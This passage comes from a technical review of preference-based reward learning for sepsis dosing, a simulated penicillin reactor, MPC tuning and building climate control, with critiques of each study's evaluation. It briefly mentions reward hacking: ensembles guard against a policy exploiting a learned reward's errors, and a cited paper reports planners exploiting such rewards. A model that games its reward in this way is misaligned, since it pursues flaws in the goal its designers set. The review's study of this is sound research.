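| Support-free days | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.06 |
| Time to shock resolution | −0.22 | −0.19 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| Discharge score | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 | −0.02 |
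| Fluid dose | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Vasopressor dose | −0.30 | −0.26 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.17 | 0.12 |

CN-PR has the strongest correlation with every outcome except death, where the survival-only and SOFA-lactate rewards correlate slightly more strongly. That difference means little. Because only about 15 per cent of these patients died, a reward with finely graded totals can reach a rank correlation with death of only about −0.62, even if every patient who died has a lower total than every survivor. CN-PR's correlation is close to that limit.

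The last column is a control, for which the researchers shuffled the scores among the stays and refitted the reward. The correlations nearly vanished, so the fitting procedure does not produce them by itself.

But the control cannot show how much of the agreement was built into the ratings. The language model read where each patient went after discharge, which is also what the discharge score measures, so the 0.59 correlation partly tests whether the reward recovers information the rater already had. The correlation with time to shock resolution, probably the outcome that fluids and vasopressors affect most directly, is only −0.22. The link with lower doses is also ambiguous, since healthier patients need less treatment.

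The results also held up fairly well in a database from Amsterdam. Tan and colleagues fitted a version of the reward without the variables that database lacks, then applied it unchanged to 4,404 patients there. Its correlation with support-free days was 0.74, against 0.68 for the survival-only reward. Its correlation with vasopressor dose was −0.45, against −0.11 for the survival-only reward. The fitted reward needs only measurements and doses, so a hospital can use it without discharge summaries.

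The researchers also plotted reward surfaces, which show the predicted reward for each of the 25 joint doses at a given severity. For patients with a SOFA score below 5, higher doses of either drug reduced the reward. For patients with a score above 15, moderate doses earned a higher reward than minimal ones. This is more plausible than what Riachi and colleagues described for an earlier reward, which led the policy to give the sickest patients lower doses. Still, hardly any patients with a score above 15 go untreated, so the predicted rewards for leaving them untreated are mostly extrapolation.

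### Death is part of the rating

Scores of 1 and 2 both mean death, so no patient who died can outrank a survivor, however good the care was. CN-PR therefore mostly refines the survival reward rather than replacing it. Its main attraction is that it distinguishes among survivors, but it also distinguishes among deaths, which is harder to defend.

Under the instructions, a patient with metastatic cancer who arrives with several failing organs and dies after two weeks would likely get a 2, while a previously healthy patient who collapses and dies on the first night would likely get a 1. The difference may reflect each patient's condition before treatment, but the program has to account for it using the measurements and doses. Hospice care causes a different problem, because a patient who leaves for a hospice gets a 3 on the rating scale, above every death, but a 0 on the discharge score that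 the researchers used to check the reward.

The doctor who wrote the summary knew how the stay ended. Doctors might describe the same early fluid dose as prompt resuscitation if the patient recovered and as fluid overload if the patient died. A language model that reads only the summary cannot correct for this, and neither could the three clinicians who checked it.

In *medR*, another 2026 project with the same senior author, Mengling Feng, researchers gave a smaller language model, GPT-OSS-20B, the full record and outcome of each stay. They asked it to identify the decisive steps and distribute +15 points among them if the patient survived, or −15 if the patient died. They then trained a policy on these rewards. In sepsis stays that the patient survived, the policy chose the same dose as the clinicians 24.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.5 per cent for a policy trained on a reward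 formula that the same model wrote.

The researchers attribute the gap to hindsight. They report that when the model was given the outcome, it tended to assign unfounded credit or blame to steps throughout the trajectory. This is plausible, but a gap of under three percentage points is weak evidence for it, and matching the clinicians' doses does not show that the doses were good. The researchers report a much larger gap for dialysis dosing, 50.6 against 66.4 per cent, but the higher figure comes from a formula written by GPT-4. With GPT-OSS-20B, the formula reached only 53.8 per cent.

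This problem affects CN-PR less because the model gives only one score per stay, and fitting then determines which doses mattered. Luck should largely average out over 25,000 stays, but systematic differences won't. One remedy would be to show raters the first 72 hours without the ending and ask whether the decisions were sound, though they would then need to know what good dosing looks like.

### Preferences computed from stated goals

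Earlier work tested the same idea without raters. In *Treatment Recommendation with Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Kamra and Liu simulated patients with cancer or sepsis and let two learning programs treat each one. A rule then compared the two treatments according to a stated goal. If the goal was survival, a treatment that saved the patient beat one that did not. If the goal also included a small tumour, tumour size decided between two treatments that both saved the patient. They fitted the reward to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula while both programs kept learning.

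In the cancer simulation, the programs chose one of four drug doses each month for six months. With survival as the only goal, 31.5 per cent of patients survived under the learned reward, against 27.0 per cent under a hand-written reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death. When the goal also included a small tumour and low toxicity, 31.3 per cent survived under the learned reward, against 29.0 per cent under the best weighted sum the researchers found, which also led to worse side effects.

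For sepsis, the program decided when to start two-hour sessions of blood purification, a procedure that filters the blood, and did not choose fluids or vasopressors. It could observe only 8 of the 19 variables that drove the simulated disease. Survival was slightly higher than with the hand-written reward, and the two versions of the method used 7 and 14 per cent fewer sessions.

Because the goal was stated, Xu and colleagues could check whether the fitted reward recovered it, and the reward did put survival ahead of side effects. This simple order of preference is surprisingly hard to express as a set of weights. When they added up survival, tumour size and toxicity with fixed weights instead of fitting a reward, some of the 37 combinations they tried produced small tumours or low toxicity but many deaths.

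Two of their findings bear on CN-PR. The first is that keeping tied pairs improved survival in the cancer simulation. Only about 2,000 of 10,000 pairs had a winner, and the rest were ties, usually because both treatments ended in death. Survival was poor when the researchers discarded the ties, as most earlier work had, but rose above 30 per cent when they kept them and set the target probability to 0.5. CN-PR uses only pairs with different scores, and most of its stays have a score of 4 or 5, so it discards many ties. Nobody has tested whether discarding them matters for real patients.

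A learned reward also beat the hand-written one when both used only survival. Some of CN-PR's advantage over the survival-only reward might therefore come from the fitting rather than the richer ratings. Tan and colleagues argue that having a reward at every step does not fully explain the advantage, since the NEWS2 reward has that too and did worse. But NEWS2 is a fixed formula, and they did not include the natural comparison, a reward fitted in the same way to pairs that differ only in survival.

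In *Learning a Continuous Sepsis Severity Score Without Hour-by-Hour Supervision*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted an hourly severity score for 29,116 patients in Massachusetts and 7,691 in Georgia without any clinician ratings. They used the rule that any survivor's stay ranks as better than that of any patient who died, counting discharge to a hospice as death. On a scale from 0 to 10, patients who died averaged 1.2 to 1.6 points worse than survivors who had started out about equally ill. So labeling whole stays by survival alone provides quite a lot of information about what happens hour by hour.

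They also tried a finer ranking, in which patients with the same outcome were ranked higher if they received less vasopressor, with ties broken by less fluid. This made the result less reproducible. At the Georgia hospitals, the rank correlation between models that differed only in their random starting point fell from 0.79 to 0.51. Zhu and colleagues suspect that doses partly reflect the habits of a particular unit. CN-PR's distinctions come from accounts of recovery and may well be more stable, but extra categories don't necessarily add useful information.

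### Where clinicians have come closest to rating treatment

No published study appears to have trained a reward for sepsis treatment on clinicians' own scores or comparisons of treatment sequences. The same seems true of the rest of intensive care.

The obvious explanation is the clinicians' time it would take. If a clinician needed five minutes per summary, scoring all 25,370 would take about 2,100 hours. But a useful study could be much smaller. Christiano and colleagues needed about 700 comparisons for their simulated robots. At ten minutes each, 700 comparisons of patient charts would take under 120 hours, which a dozen clinicians could share. A sepsis study would probably need more comparisons, since the data are noisier and doctors cannot rate the new policy's behaviour, but it doesn't seem impractical.

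In *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions*, Dyagilev and Saria (2015) designed a method intended for clinician raters. A clinician would compare data from two moments, from the same patient or two different ones, and say which showed more severe disease, or skip the pair if it was too close to call. Dyagilev and Saria argued that such comparisons are often easy even when putting a number on severity is hard.

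Their reason for avoiding outcomes also applies to CN-PR. If doctors always treat a warning sign in time, patients who show it rarely go into shock, and a score trained on outcomes will rate the sign as harmless. A hospital that relied on the score might then stop treating the sign. A clinician who directly compared a moment with the sign to one without it would still call the patient with the sign sicker.

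In the test, however, the comparisons came from a published sepsis guideline instead of clinicians. Software used it to sort moments into four stages, from no sign of sepsis to septic shock, and generated 12,000 training pairs. The better of two fitted scores put 95 per cent of new pairs in the right order, compared with 63 per cent for SOFA. Dyagilev and Saria call this encouraging but expected, because the same guideline defined the right order. The comparisons are also about how ill a patient is, so they don't directly show whether a dose was wise.

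Other researchers have used inverse reinforcement learning to infer rewards from recorded treatment, without asking clinicians whether the decisions were good. *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) and *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* both take this approach.

Clinicians' overrides of AI recommendations may be the most promising source. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes treating each override as a preference and using it to update the reward. The clinician judges a specific decision before anyone knows the outcome, so hindsight can't distort the judgement. However, the proposal concerns programmes that pay for patients' long-term health, not intensive care. It also requires a system that already gives recommendations, and a new sepsis policy can't give any until it has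 a goal.

### Language models that write the reward

In CN-PR, a language model applies a scale to thousands of cases. In *medR*, it writes the formula. The model receives summary statistics for each measurement, such as how often it is missing and how strongly it correlates with death, and picks the important ones by majority vote over repeated runs. Clinicians then check the choices and the reasons given for them. Next, the model writes several candidate reward functions as computer code, all of the form

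r = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) − λ · (cost of the dose)

Here Φ measures how close the patient's condition is to normal. It gives less weight to old measurements and shrinks as the stay goes on.

Designers can add terms like the first two to a reward for survival without changing the goal, but here there is no survival reward. The policy's total reward therefore depends on the patient's condition at the end of the record and on the doses given. Because Φ shrinks with time, a good final condition counts for less in a long record, while the penalty for the doses does not shrink in the same way. That might discourage overtreatment, but it could also discourage a long course of treatment that a patient needs.

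The researchers left survival out because it depends on much besides the treatment, and used it only to choose among the candidate formulas. CN-PR instead includes survival in the ratings. Leaving it out keeps the noise of individual outcomes out of the policy, but assumes that normal measurements are a good proxy for recovery.

The benefit over older rewards was small in sepsis. On records from 7,501 patients, policies trained on the formula matched the clinicians' doses in 27.7 per cent of survivors' steps, compared with 27.5 per cent for policies trained on a reward based on SOFA alone. *medR* also reports a higher estimated value for its policy, but another language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the reward used in that estimate.

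Language models can also compare a plan with a clinician's own. In *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026), a judge model scores each proposed plan against the treatment and reasoning that the patient's oncologist documented. It gives separate scores for the information gathered, the treatment chosen and the reasoning. The researchers concede that other treatment choices may also be defensible. Still, this method ties each rating to a decision made by the patient's own doctor, unlike scoring a discharge summary by how the stay ended.

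*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) still uses a hand-written reward, the SOFA-lactate formula. A one-point rise in SOFA lowers the reward by 0.125 points, and a one-unit rise in lactate lowers it by about 1.5, twelve times as much. Breaking a sepsis guideline lowers it by 10 points, a third of the 30-point difference between a patient who lives and one who dies.

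## Comparing controller runs to learn a process control goal

In June 2026, Gerold and colleagues published what is probably the most detailed study so far of a process control goal learned from an expert's comparisons. They used a simulated penicillin reactor, so the expert could also rate feeding schedules that would ruin a real batch.

### From ten-minute segments to 2,133 preferences

MPC works well on this reactor, but at every step it has to solve an optimisation problem covering the next 20 minutes, which can take too long on a complex plant. A common shortcut is to train a neural network to imitate the MPC's decisions, because the network can produce them almost instantly. Gerold and colleagues deliberately trained such a network on only 25,000 examples, so that its performance was mediocre and could be improved. They then tested how much of the performance lost in imitation they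 could recover using an expert's preferences.

The researchers cut 350 ten-minute segments, starting at random moments, from runs of the MPC and its imitator. They also took segments from learning programs that had got stuck in heavy feeding, so that the ratings would cover this mistake. Getting enough coverage took several rounds, because a reward network can give high rewards to states that appear in no rated segment, and a policy trained on it will steer the process toward those states. The researchers then have to collect ratings of the resulting runs to correct the reward.

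The expert saw two random segments at a time and either picked the better one or called them equal. The dataset has 2,133 preferences, about 3.5 per cent of all possible pairs.

The expert did not make all of these choices. Software labelled the clear-cut pairs by three rules drawn from the expert's habits:

- A segment in which biomass exceeds 3.7 moles per litre at any point loses to one in which it does not. If both exceed the limit, they are equal.
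- A segment in which substrate reaches 1 mole per litre loses.
- A segment that starts with more penicillin than the other one ends with wins.

The expert judged the remaining pairs. The study does not report how many of the 2,133 labels came from the expert rather than the rules, so the expert could have supplied far fewer than that total.

The rules also limit what the ratings can add. The hand-written reward already favours penicillin and penalises violations, so the first and third rules mostly repeat it. Only the substrate rule and the expert's own judgements add new information. The first rule is cruder than the formula, because a segment that slightly exceeds the limit for one minute ties with one that stays far above it for all ten.

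Another objection to the third rule comes from *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, which argues that comparing two trajectories is meaningful only if they start from the same state. Penicillin tends to build up during a batch, so a segment from the second hour will usually beat one from the first ten minutes, however well the controller handled each. From such a comparison, the program learns that penicillin is good but very little about how to feed the tank.

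### Learned, hand-written and hybrid rewards

The learned reward is a neural network with six inputs: the four state variables and the previous and current feed rates. Gerold and colleagues trained three such networks separately and averaged their outputs, a common precaution against reward hacking. A policy that exploits an error in one network gains less if the other two do not share it.

They also built a hybrid:

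r_hybrid = r_hand + N

Here r_hand is the hand-written reward, including its penalty for violations, and N is a neural network. The program adds up r_hand and N over each segment, uses the total to predict the expert's choice with the usual preference formula, and adjusts only N, so the network only has to learn a correction to the hand-written reward.

Suppose two ten-minute segments have the same penicillin level and neither breaks the limit, but in one the tank is overfed. Their total hand-written rewards are equal, so without N the predicted chance that the expert prefers the healthy segment is 50 per cent. To raise it to 95 per cent, N must make the totals differ by 2.94, or about 0.29 per minute. That is a large correction, since the hand-written reward in a good run averages a little under 0.8 per minute.

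Because the state has only four variables, the researchers could check the rewards by eye on coloured maps. Unlike the hand-written reward, the learned and hybrid rewards fell as substrate rose and gave some credit for biomass below the limit. The learned reward's main weakness was at the limit, where it penalised violations much less clearly than the other two did.

For each reward, the researchers trained 25 policies that differed only in their random starting point, and reported the best three. They ran each policy from 100 starting conditions for 150 minutes, or 15,000 steps in all. The table also includes the experiments with other segment lengths and with direct policy fitting, which come next.

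| Controller | Average return of the three best policies | Violations in 15,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full MPC (one controller) | 116.16 | 0 |
| Imitator before fine-tuning (one controller) | 96.36 | 3 |
| Learned reward, 10-minute segments | 106.83, 106.48, 103.46 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Hand-written reward | 108.85, 105.76, 104.19 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Hybrid reward | 110.05, 104.32, 100.93 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Learned reward, 5-minute segments | 101.68, 99.20, 94.11 | 0, 0, 0 |
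| Learned reward, 20-minute segments | 111.53, 109.21, 101.44 | 283, 171, 0 |
| Learned reward, mixed lengths | 108.37, 108.34, 108.18 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Direct policy fitting | 112.19, 111.29, 109.73 | 1,857, 4,376, 1,575 |

The best fine-tuned policy closed 53 per cent of the gap between the imitator and the full MPC with the learned reward, 63 per cent with the hand-written reward and 69 per cent with the hybrid. All nine fine-tuned policies also avoided the imitator's few violations.

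The ranking of the three rewards is much less certain. Gerold and colleagues conclude that the hybrid works best, but that depends on a single policy out of 25. Averaged over the three best policies for each reward, the hand-written reward scores 106.3, the learned reward 105.6 and the hybrid 105.1. The hybrid's three best policies differ by nine points, nearly three times the gap between the best hybrid policy and the best one trained on the learned reward.

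A bigger problem is how the researchers measured success. The return in the table is the sum of the hand-written reward over the run, without the penalty for violations, so they scored every policy with the formula that the ratings were meant to replace. This favors the hand-written reward, because its policies trained on nearly the same quantity used to test them. The expert's knowledge can raise the score only where it helps with the formula's goal. If the expert preferred a run for a reason the formula leaves out, the policy would get no credit for it and might even lose points.

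The formula also isn't a perfect match for the stated aim, which is to make as much penicillin as possible by the end of the batch. The return adds up the concentration at every minute, so penicillin made in minute 20 counts 130 times, while penicillin made in the last minute counts once.

Even so, policies trained on a reward fitted only to comparisons scored about as well on the formula as policies trained on the formula itself. The ratings could also help the program reach the formula's goal by giving it an early signal of overfeeding. That would be a good reason to use a hybrid even if the engineers were entirely happy with their formula.

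In *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026) combine the two kinds of information for a similar reason. They argue that learning from preferences alone can be inefficient, so a controller should also use any available numerical measurements of performance.

### Five, ten or twenty minutes

The learned reward represented the biomass limit imprecisely because of the credit problem, in which a single minute above the limit counts against all ten minutes of a segment. Biomass just below the limit produces the most penicillin, and it often appears in the same segments as a violation.

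Gerold and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with segments of five and twenty minutes, with as many labels for each length as before. With five-minute segments, the learned reward located the limit well. It began to fall just below 3.7 moles per litre, and the penalty above the limit was much larger. But the policies made little penicillin, and some of the 25 were no better than the imitator they started from. The amount of penicillin hardly changes in five minutes, so the expert had little reason to favour a tank full of biomass that would produce more penicillin later.

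In twenty-minute segments, the expert could see how steeply penicillin was rising and often preferred the segment with more biomass. The learned reward depended mainly on biomass, and the best policy reached 111.53, higher than with any other reward in the study. That policy also broke the limit 283 times, by an average of 0.041 moles per litre. Longer segments are more likely to contain a violation, and when both segments in a pair did, the pair counted as a tie under the first rule. The labels therefore probably contained less information about the limit, while the expert was giving more credit for approaching it.

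A dataset drawn equally from all three lengths gave the best compromise. The reward favoured high biomass and dropped as soon as biomass passed the limit. The best policy trained on this reward scored 108.37 without a violation, and the top three scored within 0.2 points of one another. An engineer might well prefer this consistency to the slightly higher score of the best hybrid policy, because the result of retraining would be more predictable.

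The trade-off resembles the one Assmus and colleagues described for a fixed viewing time. Gerold and colleagues instead fixed the number of labels, so the twenty-minute dataset covers four times as much reactor operation as the five-minute one. Some of its advantage in penicillin may come from the extra operating time. Using computer-generated answers, Knox and colleagues also found that longer segments improved learning, clearly in one test and slightly in another. The reactor adds a complication, because a sharp limit makes it important to know exactly which minute was at fault.

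An obvious next step is to write the limit by hand and use long segments for everything else. The hybrid reward makes this possible, but the researchers tried that reward only with ten-minute segments.

### Why direct fitting ends just above the limit

Gerold and colleagues also fitted the policy directly to the ten-minute preferences, without a reward function. Their method adjusts the policy so that its feed rates are closer to those in the preferred segments than to those in the rejected ones. One resulting policy had a return of 112.19, the highest of any fine-tuned policy, but it also had 1,857 violations, about one minute in eight. Another policy spent 29 per cent of its time above the limit.

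The best plan for this reactor is to grow the biomass up to the limit and hold it there. The full MPC can do this safely because it includes the limit as a constraint in every calculation. The directly fitted policy learned nearly the same behaviour, but small approximation errors made its biomass level off slightly above the limit. Each minute there counted as another violation, although the average excess was only 0.016 moles per litre, or 0.4 per cent of the limit.

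The method does little to correct this. It measures how far the policy's feed rates are from those in the rated segments, so it scores an error that leaves the biomass just above the limit about the same as one that leaves it just below. With a reward that includes a penalty for crossing the limit, the two errors score very differently, so the policy learns to keep a small margin.

The return is high partly because the researchers left the penalty out of the score. If the penalty is 20 times the excess at each step, it would lower the best directly fitted policy's score by about 6 points to 106.2, slightly below the best policy trained on the ordinary learned reward. The policy with 4,376 violations would lose 19 points and score worse than the original imitator. The policy from twenty-minute segments would lose only about 2 points.

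Whether an excess of 0.4 per cent matters depends on the plant. A real tank would probably tolerate it for a while. An engineer could also label every segment above, say, 3.65 as a violation, so a policy that settled slightly too high would still be safe. The researchers did not test this.

### Tuning a controller by comparing whole runs

Engineers have a longer tradition of using comparisons more modestly, keeping the usual controller and choosing its settings from an expert's preferences. An MPC's settings include how far ahead to look and how heavily to penalise abrupt changes. Optimisation software can find good values automatically if it is given a formula for performance. But Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* that the engineer may then spend the time tuning the formula instead of the controller.

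*Preference-based MPC calibration* (Zhu, Bemporad and Piga, 2020) avoids the formula by using a procedure called GLISp. The software proposes a combination of settings θ, the plant or simulator runs with it, and a person compares the whole run with the best one so far. The software uses these answers to estimate how bad each combination is, written Ĵ(θ). If the person preferred run 4 to run 7, the estimate for run 4 must be lower by at least a small margin. The software can break this requirement for a penalty, because inconsistent answers can't all be satisfied.

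To choose the next settings, the software minimises

a(θ) = Ĵ(θ)/ΔĴ − δ · z(θ)

ΔĴ is the difference between the highest and lowest estimates so far. The function z is zero at settings already tried and grows with distance from them, and δ controls how much the software explores. Without the second term, the software would keep proposing small variations on the preferred settings so far and could miss much better ones elsewhere. The researchers set δ to 0.3, so the software may try distant settings even if their estimated performance is worse by up to 47 per cent of ΔĴ.

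Zhu and colleagues tested this on a simulated stirred-tank reactor, in which a chemical reacts and gives off heat. The controller had to lower the chemical's concentration from 8.56 to 2 kilomoles per cubic metre by adjusting the coolant temperature. The person wanted the change completed within two days, a final value within 3 per cent of the target, and little wasted cooling. The software had three settings to tune. It tried ten random combinations and then chose 40 more, so the procedure took 50 runs and 49 comparisons.

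For comparison, the researchers wrote a performance formula and optimised it with another 50 runs. The resulting controller behaved about as well, but the 50 runs don't include the trials it took to match the formula to the person's preferences. In a second test, with a simulated car overtaking another, GLISp found satisfactory values for five settings, while the researchers never managed to write a formula that worked.

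The paper's first author compared the runs in both tests, using criteria she had set herself. She was a real rater but hardly an independent one, and the researchers also made the final judgement that the controllers performed well. Stenger and colleagues add that, to their knowledge, nobody has compared GLISp with more recent methods of the same kind.

GLISp needed 49 comparisons where Gerold and colleagues used 2,133, mainly because it has far less to learn. It scores combinations of three to five settings, so it doesn't have to work out which minutes of a run were good or bad. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* instead learns a reward for each step from comparisons of whole trajectories, and says its noisy results may be due to the difficulty of telling which steps made a trajectory better or worse. However, GLISp's estimate applies only to one plant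 doing one task, so engineers have to start again if they change the reactor.

In *Human-in-the-loop controller tuning using Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Coutinho, Castillo and Reis went further by asking an outside expert to compare runs of a simulated process. The process used a proportional-integral controller, a simple and very common type that responds to the current error and the accumulated past error, with only two settings. After 40 comparisons, the expert saw the resulting controller next to one tuned by random search and one tuned by a method that maps the trade-off between accuracy and smooth control. The expert chose the preference-tuned controller in three of five trials. With only 15 comparisons, the expert chose it in all five.

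Three out of five is weak evidence, since someone picking at random among three controllers would choose a given one at least that often about 21 per cent of the time. The method also did better with less data, which is odd and may well be due to chance. The two results are more persuasive together. The study is valuable for its test, in which the person whose preferences guided the tuning, rather than a formula, judged the finished controllers.

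### Learning the objective inside the controller

An MPC already contains a goal, the objective function that it minimises over the next stretch of actions. Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, fit this function directly to comparisons. The function gives each trajectory a cost, where lower is better, and this cost replaces the total reward in the preference formula. The fitted function then goes into the controller unchanged.

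A practical advantage over the learned reward in the penicillin study is that the MPC keeps the limits on states and actions as separate constraints. They don't have to be learned from the ratings, and the controller cannot trade a violation for better performance. The learned function also applies to trajectories, so an engineer could reuse it from new starting conditions. But the researchers warn that an arbitrary learned objective does not guarantee a stable controller.

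The test system was a simulation of three masses joined by springs, rather than a plant, and the controller had to bring the masses to rest by pushing the outer two. Despite the paper's title, all the preferences came from formulas. In the first test, the preferred trajectory was the one with the lower weighted sum of squared positions, speeds and forces. The learned objective had the same general form, with 24 unknown numbers. A cost of 1 in the table is the average for an MPC that uses the true formula.

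| Pairs compared | Correct predictions for new pairs | Average cost of the controlled runs |
|---|---|---|
| None (random objective) | 82.6% | 1.83 |
| 20 | 92.0% | 1.36 |
| 60 | 94.8% | 1.11 |
| 100 | 95.0% | 1.23 |
| 400 | 99.4% | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.01 |

The researchers conclude that a few hundred comparisons are enough. That seems right for this system, but the smaller counts in the table understate how many labelled comparisons the method needed. For each dataset size, the researchers fitted 20 objectives from different starting points and kept the one that best predicted the labels of 500 further pairs. With a human rater, the row for 20 comparisons would therefore have required 520.

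The table also shows that an objective that predicts preferences better does not always control the system better. The objective from 100 pairs predicts slightly better than the one from 60 but controls worse. Even a random objective predicts 83 per cent of the preferences, presumably because many pairs contain one obviously worse trajectory.

The second test shows this more clearly. The formula now ranked trajectories by how soon their positions settled and broke ties in favour of the one that used less force. No weighted sum of squares can express this rule exactly. With 20 pairs, the learned objective predicted 91 per cent of new preferences, against 83 per cent for a random objective, yet the median settling time rose from 10 steps to 16. With 1,000 pairs it fell to 8, but the controller used more than four times as much force on average. A study that reported only how well a learned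 goal predicts ratings would have missed both the slower settling and the extra force.

An MPC searches for the trajectory with the lowest cost, so it may find one whose cost is low only because the learned function is wrong there. The rated pairs may not reveal this error, because they may not include any similar trajectories. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports this kind of exploitation of preference-based rewards in sampling-based control.

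In May 2026 the same group tried to reduce the number of comparisons by choosing them more carefully. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* describes two ways to pick the next pair. The first searches a fixed pool and gives each pair the score

(0.5 − |P − 0.5|) · D

P is the current predicted probability that the rater prefers the first trajectory. The first factor is largest when P is 0.5, where the rater's choice is hardest to predict. D measures how much the pair differs from pairs already rated, plus how much its two trajectories differ from each other. D includes the difference between the two trajectories because nearly identical trajectories always have a P close to 0.5, but comparing them teaches the program almost nothing.

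The other way is to generate new pairs. The program picks a starting state far from earlier ones, runs the current learned controller and a randomly chosen earlier controller from that state, and asks which did better.

Both versions began with 20 labelled pairs and added 20 more. The researchers then ran each controller from 200 starting states and compared it with one trained on 300 labelled pairs. By the formula, the pool-based controller was better in 101 cases and the one that used generated pairs was better in 98, so 40 well-chosen comparisons did about as well as 300. The pool-based controller settled in 8.5 steps on average, the one that used generated pairs in 9.6, and the one trained on 300 pairs in 8.9.

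This is a large saving, and if it holds for human raters, an expert could finish in an afternoon what would otherwise take several days. But the number of questions is again higher than 40. After each new label, the program fitted two objectives and kept the one whose controller had the shorter worst-case settling time over ten test runs. The researchers acknowledge that a real rater would have to judge which of the two controllers is better. That adds about 20 questions, each harder than an ordinary comparison because it involves several runs.

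The rater was a formula here too, although the paper repeatedly speaks of querying "the human".

### When a formula stands in for the expert

With a formula as the rater, researchers don't have to pay experts or account for their fatigue, and they can check the learned goal against a known one. But this assumes that an expert's choices follow some fixed and usually simple formula.

De Witte, Taets and colleagues (2025), in *How to Capture Human Preference*, tested this assumption on a real robot that pushed a block to a target. They first ran simulations in which a formula replaced the expert's judgment. It added up penalties for the duration, the final distance from the target and the abruptness of the pusher's sideways movements, using weights the expert had chosen. The expert then compared real pushes, 15 pairs in each tuning run, and cared less about speed, and more about accuracy and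 smoothness, than those weights implied.

The researchers adjusted the weights until the expert's favourite pushes had the lowest costs. The weight on accuracy rose about 21-fold relative to the weight on duration, and the weight on smoothness rose about 31-fold. Even then, the expert sometimes preferred the push with the higher cost. The researchers looked for a pattern in these disagreements, including a shift in the expert's priorities during the session, but found none they could model.

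They then fitted a cost function to all the expert's comparisons and used it to tune the robot automatically, without asking the expert further questions. The expert thought the robot performed well. The fitted function also penalised a slow push with a large correction at the end, a fault the expert had never thought to include in the formula.

The study covered one expert and one robot task with only four settings to tune, so its result may not carry over to a chemical plant. Still, it suggests that tests that simulate the rater with a formula make preference learning look easier than it is. The expert and the adjusted formula rarely disagreed about the best tenth of the pushes, but disagreed much more often about the rest. A simulated rater is therefore probably least realistic at the start of tuning, when most runs are still mediocre.

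## Using occupants' votes and operators' knowledge to set a heating and cooling goal

A process expert can see nearly everything that matters about a reactor run, but nobody in an office building has as complete a view of its heating and cooling. The occupants feel the temperature but rarely see the electricity bill. The operators know which settings wear out the equipment and which ones bring complaints, but they don't sit in the rooms they control. The owner pays for the energy and may work in another city. These may all be the same person in a family home, but in a rented office they have different interests. For example, a tenant whose rent includes heating has little reason to accept a cooler room.

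Ratings from any one group therefore supply only part of the goal. Occupants can judge what is comfortable and operators what harms the machinery, but someone still has to decide how much electricity an hour of comfort is worth.

### Overrides and silence as ratings

Occupants already rate a controller's decisions whenever they change the thermostat. Liang, Say and de Nijs (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency*, built a reward from such overrides. They simulated a house with Melbourne's weather and wholesale electricity prices, and used records from a real household for the times when people were at home. Every 15 minutes the controller turns the heating or cooling on or off, and an override reverses that decision for the next quarter of an hour. Each step has a discomfort cost:

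| Situation | Discomfort cost |
|---|---|
| An occupant overrides the controller | The sum of e − e^(i/16) over all earlier overrides in the past four hours, where i is how many steps ago each one happened |
| Someone is at home and does nothing | −ε, a small bonus |
| Nobody is at home | 0 |

An override 15 minutes ago adds 1.65 to the penalty for a new one, an override two hours ago adds 1.07, and one four hours ago adds nothing. Under the published formula, an isolated override carries no penalty, because the sum starts with the previous step. The controller only misses the bonus for going without an override. This may be an oversight, but it is defensible, because one override could be a whim, while three in an hour suggest that the controller is getting something wrong.

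The total cost is β times the discomfort cost plus (1 − β) times the cost of electricity. The discomfort cost is based on overrides instead of temperature readings, but the designer still has to choose β.

This study used a formula to simulate the occupants. If the controller's decision pushed the temperature the wrong way, they overrode it with a probability of ((T − 22)/3)², where T is the indoor temperature in °C. The chance was 11 per cent when the room was 1 degree away from 22 °C, 44 per cent at 2 degrees and 100 per cent at 3.

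Liang and colleagues report that their method had lower energy costs than a simple rule that kept the house at its set temperature whenever someone was at home, and that comfort was as good or better. The temperatures don't support the claim about comfort. With their method, the house was outside the range from 19 to 25 °C for 10.24 per cent of the occupied time, against 3.13 per cent with the simple rule. On average it was 1.82 degrees away from 22 °C, against 0.49. These figures are averages over all the values of β the researchers tried, including some that strongly favour low bills, so a version that puts more weight on comfort may well do better.

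The bonus for silence is a more basic problem, because people who do nothing may be comfortable, but they may also be busy, not understand the device or have given up on it. Liang and colleagues cite a survey in which only 19.4 per cent of occupants actively used their programmable thermostats, and other studies in which 15 to 28 per cent were dissatisfied even though they could control the temperature.

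The researchers tested a mild version of this problem by capping the chance of an override, at values down to 50 per cent per step. Even the 50 per cent cap only matters when the room is more than about 2 degrees off, so these occupants still complain quite readily. Room temperatures changed little in most versions of the controller, but the total cost fell slightly because fewer overrides lowered the discomfort cost. The program had also learned its policy beforehand from occupants with no such cap. If it had learned from occupants who rarely complain, heating the house would have reduced the discomfort cost by less.

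A setpoint change gives more information than an on-off override because it specifies a temperature. *A reinforcement learning approach for thermostat setpoint preference learning* (Elehwany, Ouf and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that imitates occupants' thermostat changes without asking them for ratings. In simulations with several kinds of artificial occupant, it quickly learned the preferred settings and usually saved substantial energy. The savings depended on which temperatures the occupants liked and how erratically they used the thermostat. In a shared office, such a program would presumably learn the preferences of the people who sit nearest the thermostat or are least concerned about bothering their colleagues.

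### Comparing today with yesterday

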